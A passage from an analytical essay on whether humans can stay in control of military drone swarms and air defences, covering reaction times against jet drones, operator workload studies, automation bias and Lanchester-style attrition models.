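| Geran-5, 600 km/h | 6 s | 39 s | 1 min 56 s | 10 min |
| Possible new jet, 1,000 km/h | 4 s | 23 s | 1 min 10 s | 6 min |

Katola reported that faster drones can leave Ukraine's gun crews as little as six seconds to react, instead of about a minute. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* attributes a similar drop to the jet engine, but speed can explain only part of it. A Geran-5 flies a little over three times as fast as a Geran-2, which would cut a minute to about 19 seconds. For the time to fall to six seconds, the distance over which the crew can act must also have shrunk, from about three kilometres to one.

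Altitude is a likely reason. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly* (2025), the commander of a gun crew near Kyiv said that at low altitudes his team had "something like five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a drone. At the time, most of the jets he faced flew at only 380 to 400 kilometres an hour, but flying low hid them from ground radar until they were close. Flying high also helps the attacker, because a drone near the top of a machine gun's range crosses only a small part of that range.

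Ukraine also listens for drones with microphones on mobile-phone towers. Vivdych's *Silent final approach* (2026) reports a warning that the jets may be able to approach some of these sensors unheard. A quieter drone can therefore leave a defender less time to respond without flying any faster.

The gunner's six seconds come at the end of a much longer flight. Jet drones burn so much fuel at full speed that Russia often sends them against cities only a few hundred kilometres from the launch point, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Over 200 kilometres, a Geran-4 at top speed would fly for 24 minutes. A commander with a long-range radar could use much of that time to choose weapons and warn friendly pilots. Any forecast of the drone's path may be wrong, though, because Russian operators can change the route of some jets by radio during the flight.

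### Whether approval is the slow step

A shortage of time is a reason to remove human approval only if approval takes up much of that time. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, warns that against a target flying at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour, a delay of "several dozen seconds" may make interception impossible. At 600 kilometres an hour, a drone covers five kilometres in 30 seconds. But Saienko is talking about the whole chain from radar to weapon, and pressing a button takes only a small part of that time. To shorten the chain, he wants radars that detect targets sooner and software that classifies them automatically. He still expects operators to have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

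Other limits are mechanical. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that conventional air-defence missiles can treat a jet drone like any other target, but interceptor drones struggle to track and home in on anything so fast. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a gun crew near Kyiv who saw a jet drone appear on their tablet and, moments later, watched it pass out of reach, too fast and too high for their bullets. The article gives no sign that the crew were waiting for permission to fire, so removing that requirement would not have helped them.

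Faster interceptors will change how long an operator can see the target before impact. Ukraine is testing jet-powered interceptors that reach 600 kilometres an hour. Suppose the camera on one of these first shows a Geran-4 clearly at one kilometre. If they meet head-on, the operator has 3.3 seconds. If the interceptor chases it from behind, the closing speed is only 100 kilometres an hour and the operator has 36 seconds, but the attacker flies another five kilometres towards its target in that time. An air force can therefore give the operator more time to check the target by intercepting from behind, provided it has enough airspace.

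### How long people take

The best public figures on human speed come from an American army brigade that defended eight bases in the Middle East between October 2023 and February 2024. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that its soldiers detected, identified and engaged each drone by hand, and had between 30 seconds and two minutes to do so. These are time limits, not measured times, but the soldiers, most of whom were not air-defence specialists, met them often enough to shoot down 93 of about 115 drones. They rarely had to divide their attention, because the drones came singly or in pairs, and the largest attack consisted of five drones, 15 minutes apart.

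Most of the brigade's radars had a range of four miles, which reportedly left defenders less than a minute to respond. The fastest drone they faced flew at 230 miles an hour and would have covered that distance in about a minute. The slowest flew at 75 and would have taken more than three minutes, so in those cases the defenders must have lost time in other ways. Some drones flew less than 100 feet above the ground, too low for most radars to detect, and the older radars also showed dozens of false tracks. At Al-Asad, an airbase in Iraq with flat surroundings and a radar with a 12-mile range, defenders intercepted 39 drones in a row.

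Identifying a drone could take all the time defenders had to stop it. At al-Tanf in Syria, the rules required defenders to identify a drone by sight before firing, which took so long that the drone hit the base. One soldier said that if you "wait to see" the drone on a camera, you will see it all the way to the crash.

The brigade therefore adopted a quicker test. Soldiers could treat an object as hostile if it was somewhere American aircraft should not be and was heading for the base at the speed and height of a known attack drone. Setting these criteria before the fight, an approach Pentagon planners favour, let a person keep approving each shot. But the test could miss drones flying where American aircraft were expected, and the militants were already sending drones along the corridors those aircraft used for landing.

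Some of the delay came from the software, not from human judgement. The radar software dated from the 1990s, and soldiers had to get through as many as 14 menus and clicks before they could fire an interceptor. At one second each, those steps would take 14 seconds, as long as the two aircraft in the cube took to meet. A better interface could save most of that time without taking any decision away from a person.

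A warning doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The final investigation found that the radar had detected the drone, but the crew dismissed the signal as "too far away," "moving too slowly," or "possibly birds or trash". They misread what they saw, the kind of failure Johnson thinks matters more than slowness. Software might have raised an alarm, but it might equally have raised one for the American drone that was landing at the time.

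### What the radio link adds

A person supervising drones in flight has to receive information from them and send back a reply. On a good link, this takes little time. The aircraft that Chung and colleagues flew usually received at least six of every ten messages while on the ground. If an operator's order were sent ten times a second, and each copy had a 60 per cent chance of arriving, six copies would give the order a more than 99 per cent chance of getting through, and sending them would take 0.6 seconds.

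The delay grows quickly on a bad link. If only one copy in 20 arrives, the sender must transmit 90 copies, which takes nine seconds, for the same certainty. The drone's picture may take just as long to reach the operator first. Real losses also tend to come in bursts, when a hill, a turning aircraft or a jammer interrupts the signal, so the wait could be much longer.

Distance adds a smaller delay. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly half a second to travel there and back. A Geran-4 flies almost 70 metres in that time, which is a serious problem for somebody steering an interceptor into it but hardly matters to somebody who is only deciding whether to attack. Terminal guidance solves the steering problem without changing who decides to attack.

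### Defences that already fire by themselves

Armed forces faced the same time pressure with missiles long before they faced drones. In the Red Sea, a Houthi cruise missile got past an American destroyer's outer defences, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down less than a mile away. At 1,000 kilometres an hour, a missile covers a mile in under six seconds.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx, the Aegis combat system on warships and the army's Patriot missile system among weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The crews of these systems make their main decisions before the attack.

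| System | What the crew decides beforehand | What the system does in automatic mode | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to put the gun in automatic mode | Finds and tracks fast objects approaching the ship, and fires | Order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Which combinations of speed, height, direction and other signs count as a threat, and when those rules apply | Fires at objects that match the rules | Switch off the rules or stop an engagement |
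| Patriot | Whether a person must order each launch or the system may launch by itself | Classifies and ranks targets, and launches missiles | Veto a launch |

These systems can also work with a person approving each shot. Army doctrine required this for C-RAM, which uses the same gun as the Phalanx. The C-RAM and Phalanx crews had different roles as much because of what else was in the sky as because of the time they had.

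A trained crew with good equipment can also act very quickly. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer *Carney* said that many of its engagements in the Red Sea lasted 9 to 20 seconds, although he did not say how much of that time was the crew's and how much was the computer's. When the Houthis fired four ballistic missiles at the *Stockdale* without warning, the ship intercepted three. The fourth went off course, so the crew "let it go".

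Navies and armies accepted automatic fire partly because the alternative was losing the ship or the base. They also had reason to think mistakes would be rare. A missile has no crew, few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at a missile's speed, and there are usually few civilians nearby at sea. Crews could also reserve the automatic mode for moments of real danger. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) found both human and machine causes.

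Some drones fit this precedent better than others. A slow quadcopter is harder than a missile to tell from a bird or a friendly drone, but it leaves more time for someone to check. Fast attackers leave less time but are usually easier to identify, which partly makes up for it. The new jet-powered drones are an exception because they fly at speeds that piloted jets also use. Ukraine sends F-16 fighters to hunt them, so a rule based on speed alone could target a piloted jet as well as the drone.

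### The deadline for a decision

Some of the available time belongs to the weapon, because an interceptor has to fly out to its target. Suppose defenders detect an attacker at distance *D* and want to hit it at least a distance *K* from the base. The attacker flies at speed *v* and the interceptor, waiting at the base, at speed *u*. The time left to decide on a launch is

*T* = (*D* − *K*)/*v* − *K*/*u*

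If a Geran-4 is detected at 12 miles, the interceptor flies at 400 kilometres an hour and *K* is three kilometres, *T* is about 90 seconds. That is ample for one attacker, but if one person must approve the response to 25, it leaves only 3.6 seconds for each. With a four-mile radar, *T* is slightly less than zero, so even a computer that decided instantly would launch too late to hit the drone three kilometres out.

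Automating the launch can give people more time to decide whether to attack. If software launches the interceptor as soon as the four-mile radar detects the drone, the two meet after about 26 seconds, 2.9 kilometres from the base. An operator can spend most of that time checking the target and can call the interceptor back. Lockheed Martin's system at T-REX worked in roughly this order, with software launching the drones and a person later switching on terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the link, the arrangement fails unless the interceptor turns back when it receives no approval.

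Defenders can instead hold the launch until the deadline and let a person veto it in the meantime, but they give up the chance of a second shot if the first misses. The US Navy prefers to fire at the longest possible range. Fred Pyle, a retired rear admiral, explains in Pettyjohn and Campbell's paper that this gives a ship "decision space" and leaves other weapons in reserve. It also uses up the most expensive missiles first. Waiting is also risky in a battle between swarms, because drones awaiting approval can be lost before they attack.

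Whether time permits a human decision therefore depends on which decision it is.

| Decision | Time usually available | Whether a person can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the area, duration and permitted targets | Minutes to days before the fight | Yes |
| Release the swarm | Minutes with a long-range radar; seconds in a surprise attack | Usually |
| Approve each target | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the radar, the number of attackers and the number of people |
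| Approve each shot at close range | A second or two | No |
| Recall the swarm | The rest of the fight | Yes, if the link works, but too late for attacks about to land |

Adams and the believers in hyperwar are right that a human is too slow to decide on each individual shot. Their claim is much weaker for the choice of target, where a better radar, a simpler display or a few more operators can make an impossible task manageable. An enemy can reverse those gains by flying lower or sending more drones at once, so no single number of seconds applies to every fight.

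Armed forces could estimate more precisely how much of an engagement's time goes to human decisions, using records they probably already have. By the end of the Red Sea campaign, the US Navy was analysing the radar data from its engagements within 48 hours. Analysts would need separate times for detection, identification, approval, launch and impact, taken from the busiest minutes of an attack instead of its average. They would also need to know how often orders arrived late or not at all under jamming.

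Researchers could test whether human approval prevents mistakes by showing trained crews the same mixture of attack drones, friendly aircraft and birds, allowing them two, five, ten or 20 seconds for each, and comparing their mistakes with those of software working alone. If crews with five seconds caught none of the software's errors, their approval would be a formality even though they had time to give it.

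## How many drones one person can understand and direct

A longer-range radar gives a crew more time to approve attacks, but it doesn't help a person who has lost track of the drones. Adams predicted in 2001 that combat would become not only too fast for people to direct but also too complex. Engineers express part of this limit as fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once without loss of performance.

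### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on how long a robot can manage alone and how much attention it then needs:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1

If a drone can fly by itself for 50 seconds before it needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five other drones in that time and then return to the first. Fan-out is therefore 50 ÷ 10 + 1, or six.

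Six drones is a best case. The operator is busy every second, so if one drone takes 20 seconds instead of ten, the other five all wait too long. Operators also need a moment to remember what each drone was doing. If that takes five seconds per drone, the operator has time for only three other drones before returning to the first, and fan-out falls to four.

An enemy can further reduce fan-out, the number of drones one operator can direct, by making many drones need attention at once. A drone that can patrol alone for five minutes may need a decision within seconds when hostile aircraft appear, and so may all the drones around it. If 25 drones each need ten seconds of attention in the same ten seconds, the operator can deal with only one. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that fan-out varies so much with the task, the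 controls and the swarm's behaviour that no single number applies everywhere.

### Commanding behaviours instead of aircraft

The times in the example are invented, so its match with the Naval Postgraduate School's limit of five or six aircraft with conventional control stations is a coincidence. Chung and colleagues attributed this limit to mental overload and the fatigue of switching between tasks, based on field experience rather than a controlled experiment. The traditional solution was to add operators, each controlling five to ten aircraft, so a flight of 50 would have needed at least five operators.

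The school instead reached 50 aircraft by giving orders to the swarm as a whole. An order to follow a leader takes no longer to send to 50 aircraft than to five, and each aircraft works out its own part. The operator's work therefore depends mainly on the number of orders, not the number of aircraft.

Faults still increase with the number of aircraft. Suppose one operator gives 12 orders an hour, each taking two minutes to prepare, and each drone needs a minute of help every two hours. With 50 drones, orders take 24 minutes of each hour and faults take 25, leaving 11 minutes free. With 100 drones, faults take 50 minutes, and the total rises to 74 minutes of work per hour. If the drones could fix half of their own faults, one operator could manage all 100. The number of drones a person can direct therefore depends heavily on how often the software fails.

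### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known test with real machines took place in November 2021, at the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their own question with "Yes!" (Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, is not the Adams who wrote in 2001.)

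The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small aircraft and ground vehicles had to search the town, find a valuable target and secure it, while simulated hostile fighters and bombs could disable them. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours.

Two people took turns as swarm commander. Both had worked on the system since 2017, helped develop it, and spent several hours a week using its virtual-reality controls. Their performance is therefore evidence of what experts, rather than ordinary soldiers, can do.

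The commander wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the vehicles. The first groups went out according to a plan written beforehand. After that, the commander could pick a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. In an account from Oregon State University, Julie Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play and said that no single human could drive so many vehicles individually.

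The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On November 16, when the programme had important visitors, the team prepared 91 real vehicles and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and many of the 103 were not active at the same time.

To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software trained on earlier experiments converted these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. The commander also rated his or her own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

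About 3 per cent of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range, but the share was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day. The longest unbroken overload came the following day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The commander was then struggling to get orders to about 30 simulated vehicles through a failing network, so the number of drones was not the main problem.

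Other shifts also show little connection between the size of the swarm and overload.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| November 11, 3 p.m., in a hotel | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| November 11, 4:30 p.m., in a hotel | 26 simulated | 0 of 401 |
| November 16, visitors' day | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| November 17, noon, network failures and high wind | Up to 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
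| November 18, 1:30 p.m., two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046, for the one commander with sensors |

The scores are uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The scores therefore could not show visual overload, which might be the greatest danger for someone watching 100 vehicles. Stress probably inflated some scores by raising the commander's heart rate. The first shift in the table had the highest average score of the whole exercise, yet the commander rated it the easiest, so either the sensor data or the commander's rating must be badly wrong for that shift.

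The study supports the claim that an expert can command a large swarm for hours without being overloaded most of the time. It provides much less evidence about how well the expert does it. The study reports that the commanders completed their missions, but it does not count wrong orders or missed threats, and a person can make serious mistakes while feeling comfortable.

### What the commander could not see

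The commander worked indoors and could not see the town directly. Vehicles lost contact when they lost line of sight to the base station, which always happened inside buildings. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry many video feeds.

The positions in the headset could also be out of date. One commander recalled a period when the positions were at least half a minute late and the team kept giving orders: "We were flying blind." A Zephyr II at cruising speed flies 540 metres in half a minute, which is more than the width of the arena where the military academies fought.

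On November 17, aircraft of one model began falling in the wind just after launch, while the display was receiving no positions. The commander could not start recalling them until about six minutes after launch. A person was on the loop throughout, but for several of those minutes could neither see the problem nor stop it.

The vehicles read printed codes on walls and boxes rather than recognising real people or weapons. Each code stood for a hostile fighter, a civilian or some other object, and software turned the codes into symbols on the map. A commander who had to judge doubtful identifications would have had more to do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the amount of extra work would depend on how often the recognition software was wrong.

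The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger in the field, ran the software that passed on orders, and told the commander which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of the OFFSET exercises, describes a team with five human roles. The team's commander followed the situation without commanding the swarm directly. An operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" dealt with faulty vehicles. An army that replaced 100 pilots with one commander would still need many of these people.

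### Giving orders, knowing and predicting

A person directing a swarm must give it orders, know what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Someone can give orders without doing the other two, as the commander who was "flying blind" did. We have learned far more from the experiments about giving orders than about knowing or predicting what a swarm does.

| Study | Giving orders | Knowing what the swarm is doing | Predicting what it will do |
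|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Two operators directed 50 aircraft | No measurement | No measurement |
| Adams and colleagues | One commander directed about 100 real and simulated vehicles | No measurement, but some reports of losing track | No measurement |
| Hunt and colleagues | No test | Whether people could tell which drone had vanished | No test |

At Fort Campbell, some of the worst overload came from trying to find out what was happening. The highest score on the visitors' day came as the commander worked out which aircraft were stuck above the launch area, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest overload of that shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, during an attempt to count the vehicles still active and those needing new batteries.

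Hunt and colleagues tested awareness more directly, with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload.

The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens when a swarm changes size, as it would in battle. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people did worse when it rose by eight or more and slightly better when it fell by as much. After a small decrease, they rated their workload at least as high as when the swarm had already been that size, although several said the drop was a relief. One participant described being "panicked" by the changes.

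A commander who suddenly receives a dozen reinforcements may therefore lose track of the swarm when it matters most. But the participants were not trained commanders, and software can easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues also concede that in practice an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

None of these studies tested whether people could predict what a swarm would do, the ability that matters most to the claim about comprehension. A person may be able to predict what a whole swarm will do without predicting what each drone will do. In the earlier example of five drones bidding for five targets, a commander who knows the auction rule can be fairly sure that every target will get a drone, even if a small gust of wind changes which one. That is enough for many decisions, because what a swarm attacks usually matters more than which drone attacks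 it. But even the general outcome is hard to predict if the drones have learned their tactics by trial and error, or if an enemy swarm keeps changing the situation.

The 2001 forecast was therefore too pessimistic about giving orders. No one has yet tested whether people can predict what a large swarm will do in a fight.

### Orders in ordinary language

Speaking to a swarm could make it easier to command, which is the aim of the Pentagon's prize for voice-control software. If speech reduced the ten seconds of attention in the fan-out example to five, fan-out would rise from six to 11. But checking that the software has interpreted an order correctly also takes attention. If the check takes ten seconds, each drone needs 15 seconds of attention and fan-out falls to four. Spoken orders help most when one order covers many drones, because the operator then has to check only once.

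An early experiment shows what such an interface might be like. *Physical Robot Swarm Testbed at ARL* (Humann, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated town threatened by a wildfire, in which the user tells a virtual human on a screen what drones and ground vehicles should do. One couple refuses to leave until the user speaks to them personally through a drone. Two hidden operators controlled the virtual human and the drones so that researchers could learn how users naturally phrase their orders.

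Today's language models could do much of the hidden pair's work. They could also answer questions such as "which group is low on battery?", which would have helped the commanders at Fort Campbell. The answers would still depend on the positions and battery levels the drones had managed to send. A model given data half a minute old would describe the swarm as it was half a minute ago, perhaps very confidently.

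Researchers would have to test what a commander knows, not only how quickly orders go out, to find out whether language helps the commander understand a swarm. They should also use some real drones. Humann and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed more signs of stress with real robots than with simulated ones, and more with large swarms than with small ones.

### When the supervisor stops checking

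A supervisor who cannot follow every drone has to rely on the software, which invites automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect automatic monitor missed events that it failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people without one. Some also followed its wrong recommendations when accurate instruments showed otherwise.

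*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (March 2026) lists automation bias among the risks that could lead armed forces to misidentify targets or escalate a conflict by mistake. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre published this white paper for NATO commanders, but it does not represent NATO policy. Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues write in it that modern operations "exceed human cognitive limits" when people rely on traditional manual processes alone. This claim is much weaker than the 2001 forecast, and the Naval Postgraduate School's trouble with its sixth aircraft supports it. They see AI as a tool to support human judgement and recommend keeping a human in the loop as a safeguard.

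Automation bias can undermine that safeguard without showing up in accuracy statistics. The handbook gives the example of a fault that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time. A program that never reports the fault is 99.9 per cent accurate but useless. Similarly, if software misidentifies one target in 1,000, a supervisor who approves everything will be right 999 times out of 1,000 but catch none of the errors. An army should therefore measure the share of the software's errors that its supervisors catch, which statisticians call recall.

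People sometimes overrule the machine, as the commanders did in June when they rejected the white pickup trucks, which were easy to recognise as a mistake. The Israeli officer who felt like a "stamp of approval" had the opposite experience, but he had thousands of names to get through. These cases suggest that workload and the type of error both affect whether people defer, but the settings are too different to show how much each matters.

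Long reliance on automation can also leave people less able to take over. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre for research on command and control, warns of this loss of skill in a study of human-machine teaming. At Fort Campbell, commanders sometimes could not trust the software to pick suitable vehicles, so they selected them by hand. One said this left them "stuck in the mud" and unable to think about anything else. These commanders had helped to build the system, and a soldier who had only ever chosen tactics from a menu would probably have managed worse.

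### Whether better displays can restore understanding

Designers can reply that these are problems with today's interfaces, not with the human mind, and some evidence supports them. When the school switched from steering aircraft to choosing behaviours, two people could direct 50 aircraft, a task that would otherwise have needed at least five people. One of the Fort Campbell commanders said that tools added during the exercise made it easier to give orders and understand the situation.

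A good display leaves out most of the detail, perhaps showing one coloured area for each group instead of 100 moving symbols. Hunt and colleagues note that such summaries can reduce workload, but that operators still need to look at individual robots to diagnose faults. The display must therefore let operators find the drone that needs attention among those it has hidden, and software that fails to detect a problem cannot direct them to that drone.

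Chochtoulas and colleagues describe tools that explain a program's prediction by estimating how much each piece of information contributed to it. Such a tool might show that software labelled an object hostile mainly because of its speed, which would help an operator who knew that a friendly jet was nearby. But it explains only one label from one program, so it would not show why 25 drones, each reacting to the others and to an enemy, all moved to one side of the airspace. Reading an explanation also takes time, and a convincing one may make the operator less likely to question a mistake.

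NATO C2COE (2025) adds that some models are so complex that their creators struggle to explain their decisions. Some understanding is still possible, since people predict dogs, markets and other people without fully knowing how they work. A commander could likewise learn what a swarm tends to do by watching it in training, but would have reason to worry if an enemy put it in a situation it had never encountered.

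Researchers could settle much of this dispute by testing how well commanders can predict what a swarm will do. Trained commanders would direct one swarm against another in a simulator. At random moments the researchers would freeze the battle, blank the screens and ask where each group of drones was, what it was doing and what it would do in the next 30 seconds. They would let the battle continue and compare the answers with what happened. They would also plant errors in the software's identifications and count how many the commanders caught.

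Each commander would fight some battles with an ordinary map, some with a better display, and some with the better display plus explanations. The researchers would vary the number of drones and compare swarms that follow written rules with swarms that have learned their tactics. They would also need to compare the commanders' predictions with a simple guess that every group will carry on as before. If commanders using a display predict no better than this guess, the display has not restored much understanding.

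Finally, commanders would repeat their predictions from a paused recording, with as much time as they liked.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Better displays or explanations lead to good predictions during the fight | The designers are right, at least for swarms of that size |
| Commanders predict well from the paused recording but badly during the fight | The problem is speed, and limits set beforehand may solve part of it |
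| Commanders predict badly even with unlimited time and full explanations | The claim that combat can exceed human comprehension gains real support |

More than one laboratory would need to study this question. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* argues that findings in this field are hard to generalise and calls for shared test systems and standard study designs. Humann and colleagues built a system of ten indoor drones, each weighing 27 grams, that could be used for a small-scale test, and they list a predator-prey contest among its possible uses. Ten drones are too few to test the claim about large swarms, but they would show whether the simulator results hold for real aircraft.

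## Whether the side with fewer human decisions wins

Even a commander who understood a swarm perfectly would need time to approve its attacks. Believers in hyperwar expect that an enemy who skips approval will use that time to win. No battle between swarms has been publicly documented, so the best evidence comes from mathematical models and computer simulations. Their results depend on assumptions that a real battle may not meet.

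### Lanchester's square law

The oldest of these models dates from the First World War. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, supposed that each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemy units shooting at it. For a blue force of *B* drones and a red force of *R* equally good drones,

d*B*/d*t* = −*kR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*kB*

Here *k* is the attrition rate, the number of opponents that one drone destroys each second. In a short time d*t*, *B*² and *R*² both fall by 2*kBR* d*t*, so the difference between them stays constant. If 100 blue drones fight 80 red ones until no red drones are left, that difference is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600, so √3,600 = 60 blue drones survive.

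Extra drones add to a side's fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. Lanchester's main conclusion was that forces should concentrate. In his example, scaled down from armies to drones, 100 drones could destroy 80 and then fight another 60 to a draw. If the 80 and the 60 joined first, they would destroy the 100 and have about 98 left.

Better weapons help less than greater numbers. A force's strength is its attrition rate multiplied by the square of its numbers, so doubling the rate has the same effect as adding about 41 per cent more drones. Lanchester calculated that if one man with a machine gun did the work of 16 riflemen, it would take 250 machine gunners to match 1,000 riflemen. If faster decisions work like faster fire, a side can make up for slower decisions with a fairly modest increase in numbers.

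Lanchester's square law applies when each drone can aim at any enemy in range and fire again after a hit. Lanchester expected it to apply to aircraft because gunners would aim at individual machines. If units fight one-to-one duels instead, strength is proportional to numbers, and 100 units against 80 leaves 20 survivors. The square law fits the drone war over Ukraine poorly because Shaheds do not shoot back and an interceptor that rams its target can destroy only one.

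### What ten seconds cost

Suppose two swarms of 100 drones meet, and each drone destroys 0.02 opponents a second, or one every 50 seconds. One side fires as soon as the swarms are in range. The other holds its fire for ten seconds while a person approves the attack. In that time the faster side loses nothing and destroys 100 × 0.02 × 10 = 20 drones. The slower side starts shooting with 80 drones and loses, while the faster side finishes with 60. The slower side would have needed 120 drones at the start to make the fight even.

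| Delay under fire | Slower side's drones when it starts firing | Faster side's survivors | Drones the slower side needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 98 | 20 | 102 |
| 5 seconds | 90 | 44 | 110 |
| 10 seconds | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| 20 seconds | 60 | 80 | 140 |

A short delay can therefore turn an even fight into a heavy defeat, but 20 extra drones can make up for the delay. They would cost $20,000 at the Naval Postgraduate School's 2015 target of $1,000 per aircraft.

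The number of aircraft a swarm loses by holding fire also depends on how deadly the drones are. In the academies' 2017 tournament, each aircraft tagged opponents at roughly a hundredth of the rate assumed here, if the matches ran their full length. At that rate, a swarm of 100 would lose less than one aircraft by holding fire for ten seconds. However, the model assumes that a shot can be delayed. Two aircraft passing head-on may have each other in range for only a second or two, so a person who took ten seconds to approve the shot would miss the chance to fire.

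In this model, the ten seconds taken for approval are a disadvantage only because the enemy is already in range. If the commander gives approval a minute earlier, ordering the swarm to attack any hostile drone in the area, both sides open fire together and the fight is even.

Approving each shot is far more demanding than approving an attack early. A hundred drones destroying two opponents a second would need at least two approvals a second. If each approval took five seconds, ten people would have to work without a pause, and every shot would still be delayed by five seconds. This is a good argument against approving each shot, but it doesn't rule out other forms of human authority. The main weakness of early approval, which the calculation leaves out, is that the commander must predict what the swarm will meet.

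Human approval can also come too late to have any effect. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues simulated a coast defended by two uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026). Their software sends an aircraft to intercept an intruder only if it has both a supervisor's approval and a recent confirmation from a camera. It sent an aircraft in all 20 runs at each setting when approval came immediately, five seconds or ten seconds after the first confirmation, but in none of the runs when approval took 20 seconds.

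The intruder was in the camera's view for only about 8.5 seconds, and each confirmation expired after ten seconds, so the supervisor had about 18.5 seconds in all. The designers could allow more time by letting confirmations last longer, but the software would then act on older information. The supervisor was a program with a timer, so the experiment does not show how long a person would need.

### Adding the OODA loop to the equations

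Lanchester's equations do not model decision-making. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) adds it by giving each side 21 decision-makers who move through a continuous version of the OODA loop. The model multiplies each side's firepower by two factors between zero and one. The first measures how well the side's decision-makers keep in step with each other, and the second measures how far ahead of the enemy they are in the loop.

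In one run of the model, the side whose decision-makers were about a tenth faster on average gained an early lead. Neither side could stay ahead for long, but the early losses decided the battle. The run cannot prove that speed wins, because the equations give an advantage to the side that is ahead.

In a more informative version of the model, Ahern and colleagues let each side try harder to get ahead as its losses mounted. In one battle, the decision-makers on one side focused so much on the enemy that they fell out of step with each other, and their side's firepower collapsed. An army that makes each unit faster could similarly lose coordination among its units, though it is not known whether real staffs or swarms behave like these equations.

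### Forty attackers against forty defenders

Clark and colleagues simulated each drone in a battle separately. Attackers fly towards a valuable unit and steer around any defender that comes close. Defenders take off from the unit and head for the middle of the attacking swarm. Every drone fires at its nearest enemy. Its chance of destroying that enemy at each moment depends on its rate of fire and the distance between them, and a random draw decides the result. The researchers varied the swarms' sizes, rates of fire and weapon ranges, and averaged the results from five random starting positions for each combination.

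One battle had 40 drones on each side, with the same weapons and flying ability. Lanchester's law predicts a draw. But the attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, who had to chase them from behind. The attackers destroyed every defender and then the unit they were protecting. Neither side waited for a person to make decisions. The attackers' only advantage was a rule about avoiding the enemy, which people had written before the battle. This is only one battle, but it illustrates how a better plan can decide a fight between two sides that react equally fast.

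Across all the combinations, almost every attacker survived when defenders were few, and the share fell towards zero once the number of defenders passed a critical point. To locate that point, the researchers calculated an "effective" size for the attacking swarm:

*N*eff ≈ *A* × *N*a × (λa/λd)^0.6

*N*a is the actual number of attackers, and λa and λd are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire. *A* depends on the ranges of the two sides' weapons, *R*a and *R*d. When the defenders' range is at least about 0.6 times the attackers', *A* is roughly 5e^(−1.8*R*d/*R*a). The defenders succeed when they number about twice *N*eff.

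The researchers imagine a planner who expects 50 attackers with a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6, in arbitrary units, and can buy one of two kinds of defender.

| Defender | Rate of fire | Range | Effective size of the attacking swarm | Defenders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-firing | 2 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| Longer-range | 1 | 6 | 41 | 83 |

The longer-range drones are the better purchase unless each costs over 20 per cent more. A careful planner would buy more than 83, because the attackers need only one survivor to reach the unit. On the curve the researchers fitted to their results, about a fifth of the attackers would still survive when defenders number twice *N*eff.

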